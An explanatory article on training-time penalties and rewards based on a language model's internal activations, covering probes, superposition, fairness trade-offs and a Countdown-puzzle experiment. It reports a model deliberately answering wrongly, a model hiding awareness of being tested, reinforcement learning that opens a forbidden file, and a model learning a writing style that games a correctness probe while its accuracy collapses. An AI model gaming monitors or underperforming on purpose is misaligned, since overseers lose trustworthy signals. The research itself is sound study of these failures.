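# Side effects of penalising a model's internal activations during training

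## How training can penalise a model's internal activations

A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, called activations, performs calculations on them, and converts the result back into text. Researchers can detect some of the information in these activations, such as whether a reply is toxic or an answer is probably a lie. An activation penalty raises the score that training minimises whenever an unwanted sign appears in the activations, so training adjusts the model until the sign fades. The model also uses these activations to reason and write fluently, so a penalty aimed at toxicity may weaken unrelated abilities. How likely this is depends a good deal on how the developer applies the penalty, and whether anyone notices depends on which tests they run afterwards.

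### Activations, directions and probes

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes each one through a stack of layers. Each layer takes in a vector (an ordered list of numbers), changes it and passes it on. The vector at one layer for one token is called an activation, written h, and it usually has hundreds or thousands of entries. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that activations hold rich information about what a model is computing, but that people can't understand them as raw numbers. Only the final layer's result becomes probabilities for the next token, so much of what the earlier layers compute never appears in the text.

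h is a point in a space with one dimension for each of its entries. A direction is a line through that space along which a concept can be measured. To find one for toxicity, a researcher can subtract the average activation for harmless replies from the average for toxic replies. The result, called a difference of means, points from harmless to toxic. Its dot product with a new activation, which is the sum of their entry-by-entry products, shows how far along the line that activation lies.

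A linear probe does the same job with weights fitted to the data:

p = σ(w·h + b)

Here w is a vector as long as h, b is a single number, and σ maps the total to a number between 0 and 1, so p can be read as the probability that the concept is present. Wehner and Fritz (2025) describe a typical procedure in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*. They had Gemma-3-1B, a small Google model, reply to toxic internet comments in up to 64 tokens, and averaged the activations over each reply. A separate text classifier labelled the replies toxic or not, and 500 labelled replies were enough to fit a probe. They tried every layer and kept layer 20, where the probe worked best.

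They also fitted ten probes on ten different samples and compared the directions. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle, the average similarity was only 0.25. Many different directions inside the model can therefore be used to detect toxicity, and the penalty acts on whichever one the developer fitted.

Reading a concept from a direction in a model's activations is also better supported than controlling the concept by moving the activations along that direction. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) accepts that linear probes work well, but built a single vector that steered a model towards four different tasks when added to its activations at four different strengths. Moving activations along a direction therefore doesn't necessarily strengthen or weaken a single concept.

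### What a probe adds to reading the output

A probe for toxicity is nearly redundant, because anyone can see toxicity in the text. Wehner and Fritz acknowledge this and use toxicity as a convenient testbed. Their motivating case is dishonesty. When a model answers a factual question wrongly, a reader who does not know the right answer cannot tell that it is wrong. The text also looks the same whether the model lacks the fact or has it and states something else, but the activations may differ.

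In a small, preliminary experiment reported in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 129 two-option questions with 100% accuracy. When the researchers added a sentence saying that the user meant to do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about chance. Turning down one internal feature connected with refusal brought accuracy back to 93%, so the model still had the answers when it was responding incorrectly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues translated activations into sentences while auditing Claude Opus 4.6, and found cases where the model internally represented the situation as a test but wrote nothing about it.

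A second model that reads only the text might do as well as a probe, so the two should be compared. *Caught in the Act* (2025) made this comparison for deception, using linear probes on six models and GPT-4o as the text reader.

Once a lie-detecting probe exists, an obvious next step is to penalise activations that look dishonest to it during training, which might make the model more honest. Wehner and Fritz give this as the reason to study such penalties. They also give the standard objection, Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once it becomes a target. A model can learn to satisfy the probe while still behaving dishonestly.

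### Four routes from an internal signal to the weights

Fine-tuning means continuing to train an already capable model for a narrower purpose. The optimiser calculates how a small change in each weight would alter a number called the loss, then adjusts the weights slightly to lower it. In supervised fine-tuning, the loss measures how low a probability the model assigns to a set of example texts. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, each answer receives a reward r, and the optimiser makes high-reward answers more probable. Either kind of training can also use a signal taken from the model's internal activations.

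The most direct way is to add the probe's output to the loss:

L = L_task + λ·p(h)

The penalty weight λ sets how much the penalty counts against the main task. Wehner and Fritz used this form with a frozen probe, which stays fixed while the model trains. The penalty's gradient with respect to the activation h is λ·p(1 − p)·w, so each step pushes h in the direction opposite to w. The push is strongest when the probe's output p is 0.5 and about 25 times weaker when p is 0.99, so the activations the probe detects most strongly get the least correction. Some researchers avoid this by using a hinge loss, which keeps pushing at full strength until the activation is past the probe's decision boundary by a set margin.

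The text is fixed, so the optimiser can lower p(h) only by changing the activations that the text produces. It can weaken the concept, or it can rearrange how the model represents the concept so that this particular w no longer detects it. Either change lowers the penalty. Layers before the probe can change too, because the gradient runs back through all of them. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) applied a harmfulness penalty at layer 19 and found that the original probes had lost accuracy from roughly layer 6 onward. Layers after the probe receive no gradient from the penalty, but they receive the altered activations as input.

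The same team, at the interpretability company Goodfire, also tried penalising how strongly a model's output depends on the direction representing a concept, without penalising the concept's presence. A model that screens résumés could then represent an applicant's gender without penalty, as long as changing the gender did not change the score.

A developer can instead put the probe into the reward, as r − λ·p(h), and block the gradient through the activations. The score is then just a number attached to an answer. Fel and colleagues show what this removes by splitting the gradient of the expected penalty in two:

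E[p(h)·∇log π(text)] + E[∇p(h)]

In this formula, π(text) is the probability that the model writes a given text, E is an average over the texts it writes, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights. The left-hand term changes which texts the model writes, and the right-hand term changes the activations for a text it has already written. Blocking the gradient deletes the right-hand term, so the optimiser can lower the penalty only by changing what the model writes. The activations still drift from update to update, however, because the same weights produce both the text and the activations. Scoring the text with a frozen copy of the original model stops this drift from affecting the penalty, so that only changes to the text can lower it.

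Reward training usually includes a KL penalty of strength β, which keeps the trained model's output probabilities close to those of the original. The ideal solution to this training problem has a known form, and *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) uses it to explain the effect of subtracting an internal score from the reward. Without the score, the ideal model multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(r/β), where r is the answer's reward, and rescales. Subtracting λ times a score s multiplies the probability by a further exp(−λs/β) before rescaling. If two answers have equal reward but one scores 1 and the other 0, and λ equals β, subtracting the score makes the first answer about 2.7 times less probable relative to the second than it would otherwise have been. The ideal solution does not require any change in how the model represents the concept.

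Some methods use no probe and penalise a distance:

L = L_task + λ‖h − t‖²

The target t might be an arbitrary fixed vector, or the activation that the original model produced for some text. A distance penalty constrains every entry in h, whereas a probe constrains only one weighted sum of them, which leaves 1,999 dimensions free if h has 2,000 entries. The optimiser can lower the distance penalty only by moving the whole activation towards t, which also changes whatever else the activation encoded. The penalty is therefore indiscriminate when t is unrelated to the text, and the best-known methods for unlearning dangerous knowledge work in roughly this way. The same formula can also protect a model if t is the original model's activation on ordinary text. The term is then a retain loss, which keeps the activations where they were.

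Finally, a developer can use an internal signal only to choose the training examples. Wehner and Fritz had Gemma write five replies to each of 10,000 prompts and used the probe to pick the least and most toxic of each five. They then applied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the less toxic reply more probable relative to the more toxic one. Bhalla and colleagues describe a filtering version, in which the developer removes or downweights examples whose appeal is explained by the unwanted concept. The probe is used only before the first update, so the optimiser can't reduce the loss by changing activations to evade it. Training can only fit the model more closely to the chosen examples, including anything they share by accident. If the replies with low toxicity scores tend to be short, the model will also learn to write short replies.

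The value of λ matters as much as the route, and a value from one study does not carry over to another. Wehner and Fritz tried values from 1 to 1,000, while Fel and colleagues tried values from 0.1 to 8 on one model, using a different penalty with different units. A finding of "no damage" applies only to the penalty strength at which it was measured.

### Measuring the damage

Perplexity is the check that needs the least compute. It measures how well a model predicts text that somebody else wrote, and it is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that the model gives to each actual next token. Wehner and Fritz computed it on 1,000 samples from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Their models fine-tuned on toxic comments scored about 34, which is the same uncertainty as choosing among 34 equally likely tokens. Lower is better, so a jump after training is a bad sign.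 But the test always supplies the correct preceding words, so it can miss a model whose output gets worse only when it has to continue from its own words.

Multiple-choice tests are meant to measure knowledge and reasoning. The most common is MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), which has four options per question, so guessing scores about 25%. A falling score can be misleading. Claude 3.5 Haiku's drop to 48.1% would have looked like lost knowledge if nobody had examined the model's internals. A steady score is also ambiguous, because the model only has to rank one letter above three others, not write a paragraph.

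*Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues, November 2026) tested whether steering, which adds a vector to a finished model's activations while it runs, could switch off backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off. In 16 models of up to 8 billion parameters, steering along a probe direction worked no better than steering along random ones, and no single intervention disabled the backdoor across a whole model family without breaking the model. The study also found that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage that steering does to a model's written answers. Steering involves no weight update, as *restoring model alignment via honesty activation steering* explains, so these models could not adapt to the disturbance as a model in training would. The result is therefore not evidence that activation penalties harm writing, but it is a good reason to distrust a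 study of those penalties that reports only multiple-choice scores.

The remedy is to have the model write answers and have people or another model grade them. Even then, the choice of prompts matters, because a model can nearly keep its score for general usefulness while answering fewer safe questions. In one of Fel and colleagues' experiments, a reward based on internal harmfulness scores left Mistral-7B-Instruct with 98% of its original usefulness score. But it answered only 67% of a set of safe questions that sound dangerous, down from 91% before training. The researchers had not used this set to pick the model version.

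Accuracy on a held-out task, one not used in training, tests whether an ability survives outside the setting where the penalty applied. Success must be defined carefully. Fel and colleagues trained a model on number puzzles in which a forbidden file held the target, and counted only "honest" solutions, reached without opening the file. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, honest solving fell to zero because the model opened the file every time, which counting all solutions would have hidden. Side effects can also be beneficial. On chess puzzles, which no version had trained on, the original model solved 26% honestly, while versions whose reward had included an internal penalty during the number puzzles honestly solved between 48% and 71%.

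The usual measure of a probe is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen harmful example than to a randomly chosen safe one. A perfect ranking scores 1.0 and guessing scores 0.5. In the longest of Fel and colleagues' runs with gradients flowing through the probe, the original, frozen probe ended at 0.30. It ranked the harmful answer below the safe one in about 70% of pairs, which is worse than guessing. Probes retrained on the changed model still reached 0.83 to 0.87, so a new detector could work even though the old one had failed.

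AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can overstate how well a monitor works in daily use. Wehner and Fritz suspect that their training lowered all the toxicity scores but left their order mostly intact. The probe would then keep a high AUROC, but a monitor using the old threshold would flag nothing until someone lowered the threshold.

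## Why a penalty on one concept can damage other abilities

A large language model's activations have a few thousand dimensions, but the model has to keep track of far more concepts than that. If every concept needed a direction at right angles to all the others, a model with 4,096 dimensions could represent at most 4,096 concepts. Models get past this limit by using directions that overlap slightly, which researchers call superposition. A penalty that pushes activations along one direction therefore also changes the reading along every direction that overlaps it. This could explain the side effects, though the arithmetic supports the explanation in some cases and rules it out in others.

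### Packing many concepts into few dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated the effect in networks small enough to inspect completely. Each network compresses a long list of feature values x into a shorter vector h, then tries to rebuild the list:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of the matrix W is the direction for one feature. Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped, so the model rebuilds each feature by taking the dot product of h with that feature's direction. The vector b then shifts each result up or down, and ReLU replaces negative results with zero.

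The team gave one network five features and two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network learned perpendicular directions for the two most important ones and ignored the rest. When each feature was usually zero, the network stored extra features along overlapping directions. This causes interference, where an active feature produces small false readings on the directions that overlap its own. Rare features are seldom active together, so the false readings seldom add up, and a negative b followed by ReLU sets the small ones to zero. Interference grows as more features are packed into the same number of dimensions. According to *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025), the dot products between different features are minimal at low compression and substantial at high compression.

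Real language models also seem to work this way. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) note in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* that when very many directions share m dimensions, at least one pair must have a cosine of about √(1/m) or more, and a good packing keeps typical overlaps near that value. They examined the output layers of four families of open models, treating each token as a feature, and found that the average squared overlap fell roughly as 1/m. This is indirect evidence about the concepts that developers penalise, such as dishonesty or toxicity, because tokens are much simpler. In their toy networks, rarer features also overlapped more than common ones. If the same holds for concepts in language models, penalising a rare concept could disturb the concepts that overlap with it more than the average overlap suggests.

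### What one direction costs

Let u be the direction of a useful concept, such as medical knowledge, and v the direction of an unwanted one, such as violence. Both vectors have length 1, and their cosine is 0.3. A purely medical text produces the activation h = 10u. A probe on v then reads h·v = 3, although the text contains no violence, and the penalty applies to a harmless text. The smallest change that brings this reading to zero is to project v out:

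h′ = h − (h·v)v = 10u − 3v

The reading along u is now 10 − 3 × 0.3 = 9.1, so the useful concept has lost 9% of its strength. In general, the share lost is the square of the cosine.

Small overlaps between directions are almost harmless, because projecting out one direction reduces the other's squared length by a fraction equal to their squared cosine. Two random directions in m dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√m. When m is 4,096, the cosine is about 1/64, so the reduction is about 1/4,096, or 0.02%.

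Experiments with random directions fit this estimate. In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026), random directions in the model Qwen3-4B had cosines of 0 ± 0.02 with a direction that controls whether the model declines to answer. The formula gives a typical cosine of 0.02 for about 2,500 dimensions. Pushing activations along the random directions had no clear systematic effect on how often the model declined. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) reports an experiment that removed a direction at all 80 layers of a model and counted how many of 50 replies showed a behaviour called derailing. Removing the direction fitted to that behaviour cut the count from 21 to 9 in one half of the experiment and from 23 to 5 in the other. Removing a random direction instead gave counts of 19 and 23. Neither experiment found evidence that a single random direction matters much, though both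 tracked one behaviour in a finished model rather than its general capabilities.

A penalty on one direction therefore cannot cause large damage through chance overlap with the directions that other abilities use. Larger damage requires that the penalised concept is related to those abilities, that the penalty is stronger, or that it covers more directions.

Related concepts can have cosines far above 1/64. The overlap of 0.3 in the example would be extremely unlikely between random directions in 4,096 dimensions, but not between two concepts that share a component. The test results in *EMMA* (2025), a benchmark for removing concepts from image generators, are consistent with this. Five leading removal methods frequently made the generators worse at drawing things that look like the removed concept. Language models that have unlearned dangerous knowledge can also get worse at related subjects.

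A projection stops once the violence reading is zero, but a penalty with a large λ may drive it well below zero. Pushing the reading from 3 to −10 turns the activation into 10u − 13v, and the useful reading drops to 6.1. If v were a random direction with a cosine of 1/64 to u, the same push of 13 would lower the useful reading by only about 2%. The optimiser also may not find the smallest edit. It could instead halve the strength of the medical concept, which would lower the violence reading from 3 to 1.5.

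The number of directions matters because the losses accumulate. Projecting k random directions out of an m-dimensional space removes, on average, a fraction k/m of every other concept's strength. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) measured how this affects small models with 128 dimensions per layer. On parity, the task of saying whether the number of ones so far was odd, the models lost at most 2.4% of their above-chance accuracy when between 66 and 100 random directions were removed. On tracking how deeply a sequence of brackets was nested, they lost between 31% and 64% when 100 were removed. Parity probably withstands a good deal of shrinking because it has only two possible answers, whereas bracket depth has many. Pythia-160M, a larger pretrained model, lost 2.4% on parity and 42% on brackets when 256 of its 768 dimensions were removed.

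Penalising one direction is rarely enough to hide a concept, so a developer might penalise many. Jiang removed a probe's direction, fitted a new probe to what remained, and recovered the original accuracy in every case tested. The same paper explains this with a two-number example. If a model stores the same value twice, as h = (y, y), and the probe uses only the first copy, a new probe can still find the second after the first is deleted. Penalising one retrained probe after another could therefore spread the penalty over much of the layer. When Jiang kept removing directions until new probes failed or a preset limit was reached, most models lost nearly all their accuracy on parity and on a related task. The deleted information was the answer to these tasks, so the loss was not a side effect. The random removals are better evidence of how a penalty affects unrelated abilities.

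### A limit that better training cannot remove

Some damage occurs because the penalised concept is correlated with the task in the data, however the model represents the two. Suppose a model sorts messages by whether they need a doctor's reply, and a developer wants its decisions to be independent of whether a message mentions a drug. In the data, 80% of the messages that mention a drug need a doctor's reply, compared with 20% of the others. The mention of a drug is useful evidence, so a model that cannot use it will make more mistakes.

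Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved how many. Let A be the attribute, with values 0 and 1, and let Y be the correct yes-or-no answer. If the prediction is statistically independent of A, then

error in group 0 + error in group 1 ≥ |P(Y = 1 | A = 0) − P(Y = 1 | A = 1)|

The right-hand side is the difference in base rates, here 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Independence means the model outputs "yes" for the same share r of each group. In the group where 80% of the correct answers are "yes", its error rate must be at least |0.8 − r|, and in the other group at least |r − 0.2|. Whatever r is, these two bounds add up to at least 0.6. The average of the two group error rates is therefore at least 30%, even for a model that would otherwise make no mistakes.

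This average gives the two groups equal weight. If nine messages in ten mention a drug, a model that always outputs "yes" is wrong on 20% of the large group and 80% of the small one, or 26% of all messages. An overall accuracy score would partly hide the damage to the small group. Requiring only partial independence lowers the minimum error. If the model's rate of "yes" answers may differ by 0.2 between the groups, the two error rates can add up to as little as 0.4.

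The theorem requires the activations to be independent of the attribute, which a linear probe's failure to find the attribute does not establish. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that no linear predictor can do better than a constant guess if and only if the average activation is the same for every value of the attribute, a much weaker requirement than independence. Suppose a layer has one dimension, and its activation h is −1 or +1 equally often for messages that mention a drug and 0 for all others. Both averages are 0, so a linear probe does no better than a constant guess. But a later layer that computes ReLU(h) + ReLU(−h) gets 1 for every drug message and 0 for every other, so it recovers the attribute perfectly. The model's decisions can still depend on the attribute, and the theorem then does not imply any loss.

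A penalty from a frozen probe guarantees even less, because it may equalise the averages only along the probe's own direction. The theorem is therefore a poor explanation for damage after an ordinary probe penalty, unless other tests show that the model's answers have become independent of the concept.

Erasure methods that also defeat nonlinear probes come closer to the theorem's condition. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) built one that reduces the statistical dependence between a representation and an attribute in small steps, and they recorded how much useful information was lost at each step. In the main comparisons, the best earlier methods left nonlinear classifiers 8 to 14 percentage points above chance at recovering gender or race. One task was to predict a person's profession from a short biography after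 removing gender. With representations from DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy had fallen only mildly by the time erasure was complete, provided the method could use the profession labels. The trade-off between erasure and accuracy was clearly worse with BERT, an older and smaller language model.

Akbari and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the trade-off reflects dependencies the particular model has learned, and not necessarily a link in the real world. That seems right for the difference between the two models, since both were given the same biographies. But where the proportions of men and women differ between jobs, true independence from gender must still reduce accuracy somewhat, even for a better model.

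### Three more mechanisms and their signs

If overlap between directions causes the damage, it should be worst for the concepts whose directions have the highest cosine similarity with the penalised one. A penalty of the same strength on a random direction should do much less harm. Three other mechanisms would produce different patterns of damage.

**Unfamiliar activations.** Each layer learned to process the activations that earlier layers produced during the original training. A penalty can move those activations to values they rarely or never took before. In the example above, the strong push turned 10u into 10u − 13v, a vector about 38% longer that points well away from the original. Later layers may process it badly even if every useful concept is still readable from it. The optimiser can adjust those layers too, but only where doing so lowers the task loss or a retain loss, and fine-tuning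 data usually cover a small part of what the model can do.

If this mechanism is responsible, the damage should be broad and have little to do with the concept. Perplexity should rise on ordinary text, and moving the activations the same distance in a random direction should do about as much harm as the penalty did. Freezing the earlier layers and briefly training only the later ones on ordinary text should restore much of the lost ability, because the information is still in the activations. Slow or incomplete recovery would suggest that the penalty had removed the information.

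When the same concepts are removed from an image generator, the damage to its general quality can depend heavily on the method. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) tracked general quality with the CLIP score, which measures how well an image matches its prompt. The original Stable Diffusion 1.4 scored 25.75. One method removed the target concepts in 96.83% of tests and lowered the score to 24.57, while another removed them in every test and lowered it to 14.07. The second method's loss in quality was nearly ten times as large, which a difference of three percentage points in removal can hardly explain. Most of the damage must come from the way the second method changed the generator, though the comparison doesn't identify the mechanism.

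A probe learns whatever separates its two sets of examples, which may include something that merely accompanies the concept. Suppose the directions for medical knowledge and violence are at right angles, but 80% of the developer's violent texts describe injuries in medical terms, compared with 20% of the peaceful texts. If both concepts have strength 1 when present, the difference of means is v + 0.6u. Its cosine with the medical direction is 0.6/√1.36, or about 0.51, so projecting out the difference of means removes 26% of the medical concept's strength. The choice of examples alone has created a larger overlap than the 0.3 in the earlier example.

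He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, found this effect in the vectors that image models produce from chest X-rays. They wanted to keep the ability to detect a collapsed lung while hiding whether the patient had a chest tube, which is strongly associated with that diagnosis. They used LEACE, which makes the smallest change that equalises the average vectors for patients with and without a tube. This made a linear classifier worse at the diagnosis, yet the tube could still be detected among patients with the same diagnosis. Equalising the averages separately within each diagnosis restored most of the lost accuracy, and the information about the tube that remained within each diagnosis stayed within a margin the team had set in advance. Across 85 pairs of facial attributes in photographs of celebrities, the team also predicted the losses with a formula that used only statistics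 from before the erasure, and the predictions tracked the measured losses. A developer could estimate such losses in a similar way before training starts, at least for linear classifiers.

If a probe for violence has learned to detect medical content instead, its score should track the medical content when tested on peaceful medical texts and violent texts without medical terms. Training against that probe should make the model worse at medicine and change its violent output less than the falling score suggests. In a similar failure, a probe meant to detect correct answers learned a writing style. The remedy is to balance the examples, or to fit the direction within groups as He and colleagues did. Unbalanced data also hurt nonlinear erasure in Akbari and colleagues' tests, where the trade-off got worse as they made race a better predictor of a message's sentiment in the data.

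**Competition with the task.** The optimiser will accept a worse task loss if the penalty falls by more. A rough calculation shows how the exchange changes with λ. Start from weights that minimise the task loss. Let g be the gradient of the penalty and H the matrix of second derivatives of the task loss, which measures how steeply that loss rises when the weights move. For small λ, the new minimum lies a distance proportional to λ away, and

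rise in task loss ≈ ½λ²·gᵀH⁻¹g

fall in penalty ≈ λ·gᵀH⁻¹g

Doubling λ therefore doubles the reduction in the penalty but quadruples the increase in task loss. If λ = 1 lowers the penalty by 0.02 and raises the task loss by 0.01, then λ = 2 lowers the penalty by 0.04 and raises the task loss by 0.04. The approximation is inaccurate for large λ, but it explains why a small λ can reduce the penalty while barely raising the task loss.

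In Zhao and Gordon's own experiment, the trade-off gets worse. They trained a network to predict from census data whether a person earned at least $50,000 a year, and penalised it when a second network could work out the person's gender from the first network's last hidden layer. The table gives the gap between the share of men and the share of women that the first network predicted would earn that much.

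| Penalty weight | Overall error | Gap between men and women |
|---|---|---|
| none | 15.7% | 0.189 |
| 0.1 | 15.9% | 0.190 |
| 1 | 16.2% | 0.113 |
| 5 | 16.6% | 0.032 |
| 50 | 20.1% | 0.028 |

Raising the weight to 5 removed most of the gap and added 0.9 percentage points of error. Raising it from 5 to 50 added another 3.5 points and barely reduced the gap further. Their theorem cannot explain this last increase in error. The base rates in the data differ by 0.197, which sets the floor for the sum of the two groups' error rates. That sum was already 0.275 without any penalty, and it rose to 0.360 at a weight of 50. Most likely, the very strong penalty was distorting the hidden layer in ways that no longer made the predictions more equal.

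Detecting this kind of damage requires a sweep over λ, not a single run. The task loss climbs steadily as λ grows, and lowering λ restores most of the performance. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) reports such a sweep, using a separate model for each weight on independence and measuring both the remaining information and the useful accuracy. Competition can occur together with the other mechanisms, since a larger λ pushes activations further along overlapping directions and further from familiar values. A developer therefore needs both the sweep and a random-direction control to tell the mechanisms apart.

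### Penalties that improved the model

Penalising activations is not harmful in itself. In *Revisiting Activation Regularization for Language RNNs*, Merity, McCann and Socher (2017) added two penalties that did not target any concept to recurrent language models, which read one token at a time and carry an internal state forward. The first penalty, α times the length of the activation vector, favours small activations. The second, β times the distance between successive activations, discourages sudden jumps.

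On the Penn Treebank, a small collection of text, the first penalty lowered perplexity on held-out text from 78.4 with α = 0 to 73.0 with α = 7. At α = 9 it rose to 74.0, still better than no penalty. The second penalty showed a similar pattern, with perplexity of 74.1 at β = 7 and 74.7 at β = 9. With both penalties at lower settings, a model with 13 million parameters had a perplexity of 68.9 on the final test, compared with 74.8 without them and 72.2 for an unpenalised model with 24 million parameters. The gains were smaller for larger models. The settings chosen on the Penn Treebank also lowered perplexity on WikiText-2, from 84.9 to 81.8. Two years earlier, Krueger and Memisevic (2015), in *Regularizing RNNs by Stabilizing Activations*, had improved recurrent models of text and speech by penalising changes in the length of the activation from one step to the next.

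These penalties helped because the models were prone to memorising their small training sets, and keeping the activations small or steady made memorising harder. Perplexity rose at the highest settings because that benefit had run out and the penalties were still competing with the task. The penalties also applied from the start of training, so the layer that turned activations into predictions never learned to rely on activations that were larger or varied more.

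Much larger models can also learn under constraints on their internals. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, trained models from scratch to pass their predictions through a layer of labelled concepts. The constraint reduced performance slightly, and the reduction did not grow with scale across a thousandfold range of computing power. Their 8-billion-parameter model came within about 10% of the average benchmark score of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. The constraint made concepts easier to read and did not suppress any of them, so it is milder than a penalty on toxicity or deception. Developers usually add such a penalty to a finished model, whose later layers already depend on the activations the penalty will change.

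## Rewarding a model for its own internal signal of correctness

Reversing the sign of an activation penalty rewards the model for activations that a probe associates with something good, such as a correct answer. Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) tried this in *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, a Stanford course project, using a small model that solves arithmetic puzzles. The probe's score rose almost to its maximum while the model got much worse at the puzzles. An exact checker scored every attempt in the background, so the case shows unusually clearly how a probe can work well when people only read it and fail when training optimises for its score.

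### A probe that predicts the answer

The puzzles come from a game called Countdown. Each gives three or four whole numbers and a target, and the model has to write an equation that uses every number exactly once to reach the target. For the numbers 97, 11 and 46 and the target 62, a correct answer is 97 − 46 + 11. A program checks the answer and awards 1 if correct, 0.1 if wrong but readable, and 0 if there is no readable answer.

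Yeung and Ramaswamy took a version of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, that was already fine-tuned on Countdown and trained it for 100 steps with the checker's score as the reward. They used RLOO, an algorithm that has the model write several attempts at each problem and makes an attempt more probable if its reward is above the average of the others. The training raised the share of correct first answers from 29% to 55%. The experiments below start from either the fine-tuned model or this checker-trained model.

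Both versions reason in writing, print a marker that ends the reasoning, and then answer. The linear probe reads the layer-16 activation at that marker, before the answer is written. On 406 problems kept out of training, the probe had an AUROC of 0.98 for the checker-trained model, and a probe on the fine-tuned model had 0.90. Probes at random points in the same reasoning reached only 0.56. Repeating the experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter model gave 0.97.

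The team also looked for signs that the model's activations encoded the right answer while it wrote a wrong one. In 490 replies, the model gave a correct answer and then replaced it with an incorrect one. A separate probe, fitted at the start of each answer, averaged 0.86 at the correct answer and 0.15 at the incorrect one. The activations therefore followed what the model was about to write, and the team found no sign with this probe that they still marked the earlier answer as correct.

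### What reading the probe gains

The probe improved accuracy without any further training. When the model wrote 16 attempts at each problem, choosing the one with the highest probe score raised accuracy by 12.1 points, from 54.9% to 67.0%. Stopping as soon as an attempt scored at least 0.95 gave 67.5% with an average of 6.3 attempts. When the model answered only if the probe's confidence was high, which was about half the time, 98% of its answers were correct. With the larger model, choosing among 16 attempts raised accuracy by 8.6 points.

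Reading activations this way also works in bigger models. Li and Zhu (2026), in *HSRM*, trained a small scorer on the activations of Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, without changing the models. The scorer chose among eight solutions to each maths problem. It matched or beat a text-only scorer with about 27 times as many parameters in 15 of 16 comparisons, but a text-only scorer with 7 billion parameters did better on the harder tests.

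Choosing among 16 attempts puts limited pressure on the probe. It can make a given reply at most 16 times as probable, because the reply must still appear among the 16, and every candidate comes from the same model that supplied the probe's training examples. Reinforcement learning has neither limit. Yeung and Ramaswamy used a weak KL penalty, with β = 0.001. The ideal solution scales each reply's probability in proportion to exp(r/β), so rewarding the probe's score would make a reply that scores 0.99 about 22,000 times more probable relative to one that scores 0.98. A hundred training steps fall far short of that, but they push the model in the same direction.

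### Replacing the checker with the probe

In two further runs of 100 steps, the reward was the frozen probe's estimate of the probability that the answer was correct. The checker still scored every attempt, but those scores were only recorded, not used in training. No gradient passed through the probe. The probe read activations from a copy of the model that the researchers reloaded from the latest version each round, so those activations could change as the model trained.

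One run started from the checker-trained model, whose replies the probe was trained on, and the other started from the fine-tuned model, whose replies were less similar to the probe's training data.

| Training step | Checker-trained start: probe | Checker-trained start: checker | Fine-tuned start: probe | Fine-tuned start: checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.452 | 0.572 | 0.471 | 0.298 |
| 20 | 0.561 | 0.582 | 0.863 | 0.190 |
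| 40 | 0.687 | 0.528 | 0.957 | 0.215 |
| 60 | 0.947 | 0.385 | 0.990 | 0.203 |
| 99 | 0.991 | 0.321 | 0.990 | 0.166 |

When training started from the checker-trained model, nothing looked badly wrong for about 30 steps. Then the probe's score rose sharply while the checker's fell. When training started from the fine-tuned model, the two scores diverged almost immediately. A developer who could see only the probe's score would have concluded that both final models were nearly perfect.

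Yeung and Ramaswamy's headline losses of 25 and 22 points come from different measures. The 25-point loss is the drop in the checker's logged score during training, from 0.572 to 0.321. In a separate evaluation after training, which counted only whether the first answer in each reply was correct, the same model fell from 55.0% to 23.6%, a loss of 31 points. The 22-point loss also comes from that evaluation, in which the run that started from the fine-tuned model fell from 29.0% to 7.3%. That run lost 13 points on the training log.

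First-answer accuracy is a better measure of the damage than the logged scores, which probably understate it because they include the 0.1 awarded for wrong but readable answers. If 7.3% of answers are correct and all the others earn 0.1, the average score is 0.073 + 0.927 × 0.1 = 0.166, which matches the final value in the log.

Swapping the reward had an even larger effect. The checker-trained model and the run from the fine-tuned start had the same initial weights, settings and number of training steps. The model reached 55.0% when rewarded by the checker and 7.3% when rewarded by the probe.

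### Why the score and the accuracy separated

Yeung and Ramaswamy suspected that the probe had partly learned a writing style. They counted seven features of a methodical style in 8,000 replies from each model, including numbered steps and wording such as "step by step" and "verified". In the checker-trained model's replies, this count correlated with correctness at 0.32, and 15% of replies had at least three of the features. After the run from the fine-tuned start, every reply had at least three, and the correlation was 0.03. Given the puzzle with 97, 11 and 46, that model announced a step-by-step analysis and then answered (97 − 11) − (46 − 97), which uses 97 twice and comes to 137.

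This is an example of Goodhart's law. In the replies used to fit the probe, methodical writing and correct arithmetic tended to occur together, so the probe could use either to predict success. Methodical phrasing is much easier to produce than a correct solution, and after training every reply had it, so it no longer separated right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC of 0.98 measured how well the probe ranked the model's replies before training on the probe's score changed them.

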